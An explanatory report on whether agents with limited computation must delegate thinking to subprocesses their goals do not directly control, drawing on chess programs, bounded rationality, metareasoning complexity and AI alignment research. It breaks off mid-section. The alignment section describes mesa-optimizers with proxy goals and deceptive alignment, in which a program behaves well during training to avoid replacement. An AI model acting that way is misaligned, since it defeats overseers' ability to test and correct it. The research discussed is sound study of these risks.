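# Must an agent with limited computation delegate its thinking to processes its goals do not directly control?

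## What it means for a goal to govern an agent's thinking

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information and chooses actions, and a rational agent is, roughly, one that chooses the actions that best serve its goal. Choosing takes computation, which takes time. An agent that cannot compute everything relevant to a choice must rely on rules of thumb, stored answers, learned skills and searches that stop early. Economists and computer scientists have studied such agents since the 1950s, when the economist Herbert Simon began work on what he called bounded rationality.

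A rule of thumb does part of an agent's thinking but usually makes no reference to the agent's goal. Researchers disagree about whether an agent with limited computation must give up control of some of its thinking, and about whether that thinking can come to work against its goal. Here, the top-level goal is the objective that the whole agent exists to serve, whether or not anything inside the agent represents it. A subprocess is a part of the agent's computation that does some of its thinking, such as a rule of thumb, a learned network or a search over a smaller problem.

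### A chess program and its shortcuts

Chess is a convenient illustration because its goal, checkmating the opponent, is exact. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated how much computation it would take to pursue that goal by calculation alone. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120 variations. A machine that examined one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Storing the right move for every position is also impractical, since there are about 10^43 positions. Faster hardware helps very little. Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, can search over 500 million positions a second on the best machines. Even if each position counted as a whole variation, that speed would reduce Shannon's estimate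 of the time needed by a factor of less than 1,000.

Chess programs therefore search a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting positions are, using an evaluation function, a formula that gives any position a score. Shannon's example counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It takes off half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the opponent's total from the player's own. The program works back from the estimated positions to its current move, treating each side as choosing the move that scores best for it.

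Almost nothing in that sum refers to winning. Shannon "artificially included" checkmate by giving the king a value of 200, more than all the other terms together. The entry *Evaluation* in the Chess Programming Wiki points out that if the evaluation could account for every line of play to its end, the score would take only three values, for a loss, a draw and a win, and the program would need to look only one move ahead. Counting pieces is a substitute for knowing how the game will end, and it sometimes fails. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, the formula puts one side nine points ahead, although the other side is about to recapture.

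Move ordering, the choice of which moves to examine first, is another shortcut. Most chess programs use a method called alpha-beta search, which abandons a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative already examined. How much work this saves depends heavily on the order. With 30 moves in each position and a search four moves deep for each side, the best possible order leaves fewer than two million final positions to score, and the worst leaves more than 650 billion. The ideal would be to try the best move first, but finding that move is the purpose of the search, and the University of St Andrews' *Move ordering Heuristics* describes the ideal as impossible in practice.

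Programs instead use rules that take little computation. *MVV-LVA* in the Chess Programming Wiki describes one that sorts captures by the value of the captured piece, most valuable first, and then by the value of the capturing piece, least valuable first. A pawn taking a rook comes before a bishop taking a pawn. The rule uses only the types of the two pieces, so it can misorder captures when another piece defends the one being captured.

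### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, distinguish four standards for judging whether a program built out of such shortcuts is rational. They measure success by a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history of the environment, and they treat that function as external to the agent. An agent's design may include an explicit representation of the function, but it doesn't have to.

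Under the classical standard, perfect rationality, an agent acts at every instant to maximize its expected utility, given the information it has so far. For chess on an ordinary computer under tournament rules, Russell and Subramanian claim that "no possible program can play this way", because working out the best move uses up the program's limited time. A program that searched every line to the end would lose on time, even if the moves it chose were theoretically perfect.

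Calculative rationality is a weaker standard. An agent meets it by eventually returning the choice that would have been rational when it began deliberating, as Shannon's exhaustive machine does. Russell and Subramanian think this standard has limited practical value. They note that a calculatively rational chess program will choose the right move but may take 10^50 times too long.

Metalevel rationality takes into account the time that thinking takes. For each decision, a metalevel rational agent finds the best combination of computations and action, with the constraint that the computations must select the action. The statistician I. J. Good had earlier proposed a similar idea, which he called type II rationality. In one application, a chess program would examine whichever positions lead it to the best move it can find within a time limit. But choosing computations also requires computation,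 and Russell and Subramanian observe that this higher-level problem is often harder than the original one. Good's procedure for chess was nearly practical but, in their judgement, far from optimal.

Bounded optimality, the standard they favour, applies to the whole program rather than to single decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine could run would score better in the environments it faces. Some program meets this standard by definition. Among all the chess programs that fit in a given computer's memory, at least one must have the best expected tournament results, even if nobody knows which. The standard allows any inner workings that produce the best available results, so that program might well sort its captures by a crude rule.

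Under metalevel rationality, the goal determines which computation to carry out next, whereas under bounded optimality it determines only which program to run.

### Direct control, indirect control and goal-sensitivity

The literature has no settled terms for this difference, so this report uses working definitions. A top-level goal directly controls a computation when the agent consults the goal to choose each step. It indirectly controls a subprocess when it influences the subprocess only through how the agent or its builders design, choose, schedule, check or replace that subprocess. A subprocess is goal-sensitive if its output would adapt to a change in the top-level goal.

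Direct control is less common than it seems. Even Shannon's exhaustive machine lacks it in the strict sense, because it runs through the variations in a fixed order and checks for a win or loss only at the end of each one. The search is still fully goal-sensitive, because if the definition of a win changed, the same procedure would find the best move for the new game.

The piece values and the capture rule are different, and a real variant of chess shows how. In Antichess a player wins by losing all their pieces or by having no legal move left. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, estimated what each piece is worth from the results of games on Lichess, a free chess server. For ordinary chess the estimates come out close to the traditional values, so the old table is a good guide in the game it was made for. In Antichess, across about 1.6 million games, most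 pieces have negative value. A queen is about 1.4 times as great a liability as a pawn, a rook about equal to a pawn, and the king close to neutral. A program that kept Shannon's table would guard its queen all the way to defeat. The capture rule would go on putting the opponent's queen at the top of the list, although taking it does the opponent a favour. Neither shortcut is goal-sensitive. (Turning the signs around would not be enough to make a strong player either, since Pav believes that position matters much more than material in Antichess.)

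Some subprocesses are goal-sensitive although they never refer to the goal. One example is the history heuristic, a method of move ordering that the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer invented in 1983. According to *History Heuristic* in the Chess Programming Wiki, the program keeps a counter for each move and raises it whenever the move causes a cutoff, typically by the square of the search depth. It then tries moves with high counts earlier, whatever the position. The table of counters contains no information about winning, but the cutoffs depend on the scores, so the table would favour different moves if the program scored positions correctly for Antichess. The table is sensitive to the goal only through the evaluation function. If a programmer changed the rules of the game and forgot to change that function, the table would still favour moves that are good by the old piece values.

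A goal can have strong control over an agent's thinking even when that control is indirect. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network to evaluate chess positions, trained on the scores that searches of moderate depth gave to millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in 60,000 fast games against the handwritten evaluation, the network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. The developers removed the handwritten evaluation entirely in Stockfish 16.1. For the current version, Stockfish 19, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from another program, Leela. So the network learns to reproduce another system's estimates, and the goal of winning has its effect when the developers play versions against each other and keep the stronger one.

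### Handing over work and losing control of it

Here, an agent delegates when it leaves part of its thinking to a subprocess that its top-level goal does not directly control. It loses control of that part when the subprocess can produce a result that works against the goal and neither the agent nor the process that designs it would catch the error.

Move ordering in chess programs shows how a process that controls only the order of a search can come to affect its answer. In plain alpha-beta search to a fixed depth, a bad order wastes time but doesn't change the final score, because the search skips only moves it has shown to be irrelevant. Modern programs also skip moves they haven't shown to be irrelevant. Stockfish's *General terms* describes late move pruning, in which the program searches the first few moves in the order and then drops the remaining quiet ones, roughly those that capture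 nothing and make no immediate threat. If the ordering puts a quiet winning move twelfth, the program may never search it, and the rest of that search may not reveal the omission. A milder technique, late move reductions, searches the doubtful moves less deeply, which leaves some chance of noticing a mistake.

Even with pruning, the loss of control is partial. The developers can learn from game results whether the technique does more harm than good, although this won't help in a game where it has already discarded the winning move. Even if the pruning rule sorts moves badly, nothing in this example has an aim that competes with winning. A mesa-optimizer would be a more serious matter. This is a program, found by an optimization process such as training, that itself searches for options that score well on an objective of its own.

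### Three readings of "must"

The claim that a limited agent must delegate can mean that no possible agent could avoid delegating. This claim needs a proof, and a single counterexample would refute it. Shannon's numbers do not prove it. One could write a chess program that makes no estimates and searches only for checkmate. It would lose every game on time, but it shows that the amount of computation that exact calculation requires does not force every agent to use an evaluation function. Even this program may not direct all of its own thinking, since it works through the variations in an order it did not choose.

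A weaker claim is that any efficient agent will delegate, because an agent that did not would do worse with the same resources. Shannon's numbers are good evidence for this claim. In most positions, a program that has to move before its clock runs out cannot calculate to the end of the game, and it will play better with a rough estimate than with none. The claim leaves open how much to delegate and how closely to check the result.

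The claim can also be about present methods, meaning that agents as engineers now build them do delegate. Stockfish, for example, has recently moved from a formula that a person can read to a trained network that is more accurate and harder to inspect. Such examples are useful evidence about the systems people will actually use, but they don't establish that agents built by another method would also have to delegate. Even with a proof about all possible agents, an engineer would still have to find out whether the delegation in a given system is dangerous.

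### Five positions

Some hold that no agent can direct all its thinking, because choosing a computation takes a further computation, so at some point the agent has to run one it did not choose. Others, chiefly in AI alignment, expect the parts of a capable agent to develop their own aims, which may conflict with the top-level goal. A third group, which can draw on Russell and Subramanian, replies that a goal can govern thinking without directing each step, through the design of the program and the scheduling of its parts. Another view, from philosophy, is that a goal governs a habit or routine as long as the agent would correct the routine if it began to work against the goal. The most sceptical position is that many agents have no top-level goal beyond the workings of their parts, and so no goal whose control the parts could escape.

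## The case that no agent can direct all of its own thinking

An agent that directs its own thinking has to choose what to think about and by what method. Choosing is also thinking, so the agent would have to direct that too, and then the thinking that went into directing it. Hanti Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, finds this pattern in everyday decisions. To make a decision, people consider certain alternatives and apply a certain rule. Choosing those alternatives and that rule is a further decision, which needs its own alternatives and rule. In practice people stop at some point, and Lin wants to explain why it is rational to stop there.

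In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad describes the regress as a series of decision problems. At the lowest level, a person decides how much to save for retirement this year. The next level adds ways of working out the amount to the options, and the level above that adds ways of choosing among those methods. Each level seems to improve on the one below it for the same reason, so there is no obvious place to stop. But the effort needed to solve the problem rises rapidly with each level, and the benefit of going higher soon shrinks.

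No machine could exist in which the top-level goal has chosen every computation. Choosing a computation takes an earlier computation, so if the goal had chosen them all, each would have another before it. But a machine that started at some moment, and that takes at least some minimum time over each operation, has carried out only finitely many operations. One of them came first, so nothing in the machine chose it.

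Even if a single decision procedure handled every level, including decisions about itself, it would not have chosen its initial code. A program can examine and rewrite its own code, but it is already running when it first does so, and it judges the new code by the standards it started with.

The starting standards need not be arbitrary. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, points to a remark Alan Turing made in 1950 about machines that reason by logic. At each stage the rules of logic permit a very large number of next steps, and Turing thought that the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, even when both reason soundly. Some maxims for choosing steps might come from an authority, such as the programmer, and the machine might produce others itself by induction from experience. Even those would depend on the rule of induction it used.

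The proof alone places only one operation outside the goal's direct control, but a simple count shows that there are far more. Suppose consulting the goal takes ten elementary operations and determines one further operation. If the machine does one thing at a time and no operation belongs to two consultations, it can choose at most a tenth of its operations individually. It can get more done by letting one consultation launch a long computation, as when a chess program decides to search one move deeper. The steps inside that computation then run without consulting the goal again.

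The regress establishes that every possible agent must delegate some of its thinking, on the strongest of the three readings of "must". Delegating need not mean losing control, because the agent's designers may have carefully picked the operations it did not choose, and those operations may be fully goal-sensitive, as they are in Shannon's exhaustive chess machine.

### Lipman's infinite ladder

Economists ran into the same regress when modeling people for whom thinking takes time and effort. The statistician Leonard Savage observed in 1967 that expected utility theory, taken literally, requires a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute that digit, even if the prize isn't worth the effort. A natural fix is to assume people use the best decision procedure after accounting for the effort of thinking. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, explains why this fix looks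 inconsistent. If people choose actions imperfectly because choosing well takes effort, they should also choose procedures, and procedures for choosing procedures, imperfectly for the same reason.

Lipman argues that the regress does not rule out a consistent theory. In one of his examples, an agent chooses between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number, so its information determines which option pays more, but it doesn't know which one does. Lipman represents this kind of ignorance by letting the agent treat logically impossible states of the world as possible, such as one in which a number that has factors is prime, and he represents computation as ruling out some of those states.

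The options at level 0 are the two payments. Level 1 adds every procedure that runs some computations and then picks a payment based on the results. These procedures bring new uncertainty, because the agent may not know how long a computation will take or whether its calculator can handle 500 digits. Level 2 therefore adds procedures that also investigate those questions, for instance by consulting a book of algorithms, and so on for higher levels. Lipman asks whether this construction ever reaches a complete set of options, one that already contains every way of investigating the agent's uncertainty about the options in it. Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point, because repeating the construction leaves it unchanged.

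The finite levels are generally not enough. A procedure might investigate something from level 0, then something from level 1, then something from level 2, and so on without end. Because it draws on every finite level, it belongs to none of them, so pooling them still leaves it out. Lipman therefore continues the construction past the finite levels. Level ω pools all the finite levels, level ω+1 adds procedures for investigating everything in level ω, and so on through the infinite ordinals, which number the positions that come after all the finite ones.

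The proof that this eventually stops depends on counting. A history is a sequence of computations together with their results. If each computation has at most L possible outputs, a procedure can generate at most 1 + L + L² + L³ + … histories, so it can draw on only a limited number of levels. Some ordinals are so large that any collection of that many lower levels stays below some earlier level. At such an ordinal, every procedure the construction could add already belongs to a lower level, so the set of options is complete. Lipman also has to limit how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can use. Without that limit, there would be a computation for every subset of the possible states. Because a set always has more subsets than members, no description of the agent's uncertainty could then cover all its options.

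Once the set is complete, there is no further level at which the agent might choose badly. It takes the option it perceives to be best, and Lipman argues that it's hard to see why an agent would do anything else. On this view, economists may assume an "optimal" procedure after all, as long as "optimal" means best according to the agent's own perceptions, which may be badly wrong.

The infinite levels are the smaller obstacle to applying the theorem to a real machine, which has finite memory and often a deadline. Lipman shows that the finite levels suffice if computations have finitely many possible outputs, procedures have a bounded number of steps, and each computation uses only finitely many aspects of the uncertainty. An ordinary computer with a time limit plausibly meets these conditions. But the complete set of options is still infinite, and the machine can't compare infinitely many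 options before it starts.

The agent in Lipman's model doesn't have to compare the options, because the model takes the agent's perceptions as given. Lipman describes these as primitive, "gut-level" preferences that the agent has before it computes anything. He also says that the modeller, not the agent, climbs the ladder, and that the result is nonconstructive, meaning that it proves a suitable set of options and perceptions exists without showing how to find them. In a physical machine, some computation that the agent did not choose has to produce the initial ranking of options, so the theorem does not refute the mechanical argument. Lipman also notes that no procedure in the complete set can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so the agent never resolves all the uncertainty it faces.

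Thorstad doubts that such limits describe a problem bounded agents face, and adds that a limit is of little use unless it contains something rational to do. He cites the economist Philippe Mongin, who found in 2000 that a solution exists only if the agent's deliberation leads to the same action whatever the state of the world, which means the agent ignores its evidence.

A more modest way out is to stop deliberating at some level and accept an option that is good enough, or "satisfice", as the philosopher Jon Elster proposed in 1983. Thorstad objects that this doesn't end the regress either. Someone who satisfices when booking a hotel room has to decide what counts as good enough, in which order to look at rooms and when to lower their standards, and they can deliberate about each of these. The objection counts against satisficing as a justification for stopping, but it doesn't prevent agents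 from stopping, and every agent does stop. Thorstad's own answer to the regress is to judge the action, the deliberation and the choice of deliberation separately, each by its own standard.

### Dividing up the time for thought

An agent could accept one process it did not choose and use it to choose the rest of its thinking as well as possible. Computer scientists call this metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that doing this perfectly is hard even in simple settings.

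One of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples is a newspaper company that delivers in three cities. By midnight it has the next day's orders, and by 5 a.m. each city's fleet of trucks needs its routes. The company has default routes for each fleet and can save money by improving them with an anytime algorithm, which it can stop at any moment and which gives better answers the longer it runs. Each city has a performance profile, which gives the saving for each amount of computing time. Conitzer and Sandholm make the problem as easy as they can by assuming that the company knows all three profiles exactly.

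With five hours, the company can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all six on the third city. Five hours on the third city can save no more than 2.5, since no five-hour plan saves more, so the sixth hour there must add at least 1.5. If the company had already spent five hours on the first two cities when it found a sixth, it could no longer follow the best six-hour plan.

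In the general problem, an agent has m tasks and N steps of computing time. If the agent gives task i a total of Nᵢ steps, it gains fᵢ(Nᵢ), where fᵢ never falls as Nᵢ increases. The problem is to decide whether some division of the steps gains at least a target K in total. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed division in polynomial time, but the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves every case of the agent's problem in polynomial time.

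The proof is a reduction that turns any case of knapsack, a problem already known to be hard, into a case of dividing up time. In knapsack, each item has a size and a value, and the problem is to decide whether one can choose items with a total size of at most C and a total value of at least V. Conitzer and Sandholm turn each item of size c and value v into a task that gains nothing for its first c steps, then one unit per step for v steps, and nothing after that. They set the available time to C + V steps and the target gain to V.

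For example, a knapsack problem might have three items with weights of 3, 4 and 5 and values of 4, 5 and 6, and require a total value of at least 9 at a total weight of at most 7. In the corresponding problem of dividing steps between tasks, the agent has 16 steps and needs a gain of at least 9. The first two items solve the knapsack problem, and the agent can likewise spend 7 steps on the first task and 9 on the second, which uses all 16 steps and gains 4 + 5 = 9. The first and third items are worth 10 but weigh 8, which is over the limit. Setting up the first and third tasks likewise takes 8 steps, so only 8 steps are left to produce any gain, one short of the target.

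The correspondence holds for any set of items. A gain of V takes V productive steps, which leaves at most C of the C + V steps for set-up. The tasks whose set-up the agent completes therefore correspond to items that fit in the knapsack, so a fast method for dividing up computing time would also solve knapsack quickly.

### Choosing what to find out

In the newspaper example, the company knows what more thinking will achieve. When an agent doesn't know this, metareasoning is hard in other ways. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig at one of three sites, or not dig and gain 1 unit. The first site has gold worth 5 units with probability 1/8, the second has silver worth 3 with probability 1/2, and the third has copper worth 2 with probability 1/2. The robot has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three, and the gold and copper tests take two each.

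The robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, since copper could no longer change its decision. If it doesn't, it should test for copper. So the best plan depends on results the robot doesn't have yet. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that even deciding which option to evaluate first is NP-hard, or at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. It remains NP-hard when each option allows at most one test, with two possible results, and the only values are −1, 0 and 1. The same mathematics applies when the robot is choosing between steps of calculation instead of physical tests.

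They consider their result about identifying a situation the most significant. In their example, a robot at the edge of a floor faces a gap that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping a hole is worth 1, but either move in the wrong place destroys the robot. It can check whether it is inside a building, whether a dropped object makes a sound and whether it can walk around the gap. The best first check depends on how many it has time for. If it has time for one, it should check whether it is inside a building, because only that answer can be enough on its own. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping an object, which gives an expected value of 5/12, while starting with either of the others gives at most 1/3.

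In general, this problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe that its hardest problems are harder than the NP-complete ones. The problem is this hard because the agent must plan a reply to every answer it might get. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the problem is still NP-hard when the true situation fixes every answer in advance. To confirm one situation, the agent has to rule out all the others, and each question rules out a particular group of them. Finding a few questions that together rule out all the others is the set cover problem, another standard hard problem.

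### How hard metareasoning is in practice

These results concern exact solutions in the worst case, and Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend them as an argument against metareasoning. The result about dividing up time is especially limited because it shows only weak NP-completeness, which allows for algorithms that are fast when the numbers are moderate. One such algorithm builds a table of the best total saving for each amount of time, adding one task at a time. If the newspaper company plans its five hours to the minute, the table takes fewer than 150,000 additions, which is trivial for a computer. The method becomes impractical only when the agent has an enormous number of steps to divide. The proof about digging also starts from knapsack, so by itself it shows no more than weak hardness. The proof about identifying a situation doesn't have this limitation, because it starts from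 set cover, which involves no large numbers.

Dividing up time is also easy when returns diminish, so that each additional step on a task gains no more than the one before. The agent can then give each step to whichever task would gain most from it. This rule can't choose between the knapsack tasks, because the first step gains nothing on any of them. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that real algorithms often depart from diminishing returns in this way, because many need a set-up phase before they improve anything. A route planner may also stop finding improvements when it swaps two parts of a route at a time, then find more when it tries three.

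The more important gap is that an agent rarely needs the perfect division of its time. Fast approximation algorithms for knapsack can get within any chosen percentage of the best value. Conitzer and Sandholm leave fast methods for near-optimal metareasoning to future research. They also list "meta-metareasoning algorithms" to control the metareasoning as future work, so the regress is also a practical problem for people who build agents.

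A later result, from Christopher Lin and colleagues' *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), looks more encouraging. They study agents whose situation can change while they plan, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each moment the agent can run its planning algorithm for one more step or act on the plan it has. They treat this choice as a second planning problem, in which each state includes both the situation in the world and the exact internal state of the planning algorithm. They prove that solving this second problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planning algorithm to the end.

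This doesn't contradict the hardness results. Christopher Lin and colleagues measure the extra work against the running time of the planning algorithm, which may already be very long, while Conitzer and Sandholm measure it against the length of the problem's description. The rover also has a single algorithm and decides only whether to keep running it, so it doesn't face the kind of choice that arises with several cities or several questions.

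Even a polynomial increase in computation time can be far too large. If the planning algorithm passes through a million internal states and the world has 10,000 possible situations, the combined problem has ten billion states. Christopher Lin and colleagues call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical" for several reasons. Their proof builds the combined problem by running the planning algorithm to completion, which defeats the purpose of deciding whether to run it. It also assumes that the agent knows in advance how the algorithm will progress. And metareasoning itself takes appreciable time, so the agent has to decide how much time to give it, which starts the regress again. They instead use an approximation that considers only one further step of thinking at a time.

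The complexity results therefore support the weaker reading of "must", that an efficient agent will delegate. They don't rule out an agent that finds the perfect allocation of its thinking but takes too long to do so. They give good reason to expect that agents which have to act in time will often allocate their thinking by fixed rules and rough estimates, and that some of those rules will waste time. They are much weaker evidence of how much time will be wasted, because that depends on the approximations available for the problems an agent actually meets.

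Neither argument shows that the undirected part of an agent has an aim of its own. A rule that gives each hour to the city with the largest immediate saving may cost the newspaper company money, but the rule has no other goal. The regress argument applies even to a pocket calculator, which also starts with an operation it did not choose.

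## The case that the parts will come to pursue aims of their own

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, expect delegation to harm a limited agent in ways beyond wasting its time. They argue that a subprocess often needs a goal of its own to solve a hard problem, and that this goal will usually differ from the agent's. This difference could matter more when the subprocess is more capable.

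### Subgoals, pointers and search

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on and is itself made of parts. They give three reasons the parts might work against each other, which they call subgoals, pointers and search.

Splitting a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to do it. An agent that builds houses might start a subprocess to build the stairs. If its only goal is the stairs, the subprocess might propose a staircase that leaves no room for bedrooms. In a more alarming example, an agent trying to save the world starts a subprocess to make money. The subprocess suggests plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world to make more of it.

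Making the subprocess value stairs only as part of a house would tie its subgoal to the main goal, but it would then have to understand the whole house to judge what each staircase adds. The agent would contain a second house-builder. The alignment argument depends on the claim that a subprocess saves work only if its problem is smaller than the agent's, which means it can't pursue the whole goal. The agent has to give it a simpler instruction, and a capable subprocess may find ways to satisfy that instruction without serving the goal.

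Demski and Garrabrant think this may be manageable when people or an agent deliberately design the subprocess. But an agent can break a problem down only as far as it knows how, and after that it has to search by trial and error. Programmers already do this when they train a translation system instead of writing one. If the search covers a rich enough range of programs, it may find one that is itself an optimizer. Nobody chose that program's objective, and the search kept the program only because its results were good.

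Reducing a subprocess's problem does not necessarily change its aim. The problem can be smaller because the subprocess considers fewer options, looks less far ahead or uses an easier objective, and only an easier objective gives it a different aim. For example, when a chess program examines the replies to a single move, it works on a smaller problem but uses the same evaluation function as the rest of the search. So a subprocess must leave something out, but it takes a further argument to show that it will leave out part of the goal.

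### Why training might produce an optimizer

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make this argument about systems that people train. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how a system works internally, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does no searching; the person who looked for a good design did that.

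In machine learning, the base optimizer is the training process, which usually adjusts a neural network in small steps to improve its score on the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues coined the term mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. They call the objective that guides its search the mesa-objective. They stress that the mesa-optimizer is the network itself running a particular kind of algorithm, not a small agent inside it. Once training ends, the base objective affects the network's output only through the changes that training has already made to the network.

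Training and the finished network can divide the work of finding good actions between them. For a simple game such as tic-tac-toe, training can do it all, because a few rules are enough for perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why a varied environment might favour leaving some of the work to the network. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit cuts the set of candidate policies in half. Training supplies P bits in total, and the environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of training's bits, and training spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation then gets

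(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the x that makes this total largest.

Suppose that training supplies 1,000 bits and that building a network able to do 20 bits of searching takes 300 of them. With 10 situations, a network that doesn't search gets 100 bits in each, and one that does gets 70 + 20 = 90. With 100 situations, the first gets 10 bits in each and the second gets 7 + 20 = 27. The network that searches does better once there are more than 15 situations, because training has to supply the ability only once and the network can use it in every situation.

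The assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy is a strong one. Chess positions are nearly all different, yet the same piece values help in most of them. When a heuristic carries over between situations, training doesn't have to divide its effort among as many separate policies, and search has less of an advantage. Chess still supports the general argument for search, since the best programs combine learned heuristics with a search during the game. Programmers wrote that search, but Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible that a network without one would have to learn something similar to play well.

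Training also tends to favour simple programs, and a search can be a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. For example, a procedure for finding a path through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn through one long maze. If training favoured short programs strongly enough, it might find the general procedure even if it used only one maze. Favouring fast programs would instead make search less likely, and Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem cannot be a mesa-optimizer.

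Training may not find a mesa-optimizer even when one would score best. Training improves a network in small steps, so it needs a path along which nearly every step helps, and much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before the algorithm helps at all. Hubinger and colleagues offer these as theoretical considerations and describe the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers as very poorly understood.

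### Why its objective might be a proxy

A mesa-optimizer could in principle have the base objective as its own, but training selects networks by their outputs, so it can also produce one with a different objective that leads to the same outputs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will score equally well until they enter a maze with blue doors and red objects. They call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in every situation it might meet. When many objectives fit the training data, they expect most successful mesa-optimizers to be pseudo-aligned.

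Limited computation can lead training to favor a substitute objective. A mesa-optimizer that pursued the base objective itself would have to work out, while acting, which things around it contribute to that objective. Training can do this work in advance by giving it an objective made up of proxies, which are things that usually contribute to the base objective. The network can then use more of its computation for planning, so even an imperfect proxy may give better results than the correct objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to realize that doing so would slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

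Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network trained in small steps might first become good at pursuing proxies and only later, if at all, come to pursue the base objective. Their reason is that a network pursuing a proxy needs to know how its actions affect the proxy, but to pursue the base objective through that proxy, it also needs to know how the proxy affects the base objective.

They give several examples of how a proxy could fail in a cleaning robot. A robot that wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible will clean well until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. A robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner may vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. A third robot wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and it cleans only because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It would stop if it understood the world better, so a limit on its thinking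 keeps it useful.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer behaves well during training without sharing the base objective. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that behaves well to avoid being replaced while it looks for signs that training has ended. They argue that testing alone may never expose such a program.

### Evolution's shortcut

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on decision theory and AI alignment, draws a similar argument from human evolution. Dai argues that if evolution had given people the single goal of maximizing their inclusive fitness (roughly, the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on), they wouldn't have had enough computing power to find a good way to achieve it. Evolution instead gave them goals that would have been useful subgoals in their ancestors' environment, such as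 eating tasty food and making friends and allies. People keep pursuing these goals in new environments, whether or not the goals still serve fitness.

A commenter who signs as Eli doubts that indirect goals have any real advantage. Eli argues that storing goals takes up almost none of a mind's size, so in principle a brain much like a human one could aim at spreading its genes. On this view, people's indirect goals may show only that evolution is a limited search process. The point about size doesn't answer Dai's argument, which concerns the computation needed to derive subgoals rather than the space needed to store the goal. The point about evolution is harder to answer from the human case alone, because human goals might look the same whether they were a good solution or just an easy one for evolution to reach.

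In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) use an economic model to separate the two possibilities, asking which goals would be best for an agent with a given flaw. Their agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. Accepting leads to success, meaning survival and reproduction, with probability p, and rejecting does so with probability q. The agent sees only noisy signals of p and q. It gets 1 unit of utility from success and may also get y units from accepting, whether or not it succeeds. Samuelson and Swinkels look for the y that makes success most likely.

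If the agent interprets its signals perfectly, the best y is zero and it should care only about success, but otherwise the best y is almost never zero. For example, suppose the agent always underestimates the benefit of eating by 0.1. When eating would raise its chance of success by 0.05, it believes eating would lower the chance by 0.05 and refuses. Setting y to 0.1 gives the agent a liking for food that exactly cancels the mistake. So an agent with a flaw in its thinking can serve a goal better by also wanting something else.

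In this model, the agent's flaw is a lack of knowledge, not a lack of computing power. The agent has to interpret every signal by the same rule, however reliable each one is, because evolution can't build a detailed understanding of the world into it. Samuelson and Swinkels find that the extra liking should cover only the part of an action's value that the agent doesn't already understand. People who like sex and know what leads to it don't need a separate liking for courtship. An agent that understood more would therefore need fewer extra aims.

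### A bird that does better by wanting novelty

Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested the idea in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), with human designers in place of evolution. In their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors, each three squares long. One worm is present at a time, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designers want the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and it sometimes has to look eight steps ahead to find a plan that reaches the worm.

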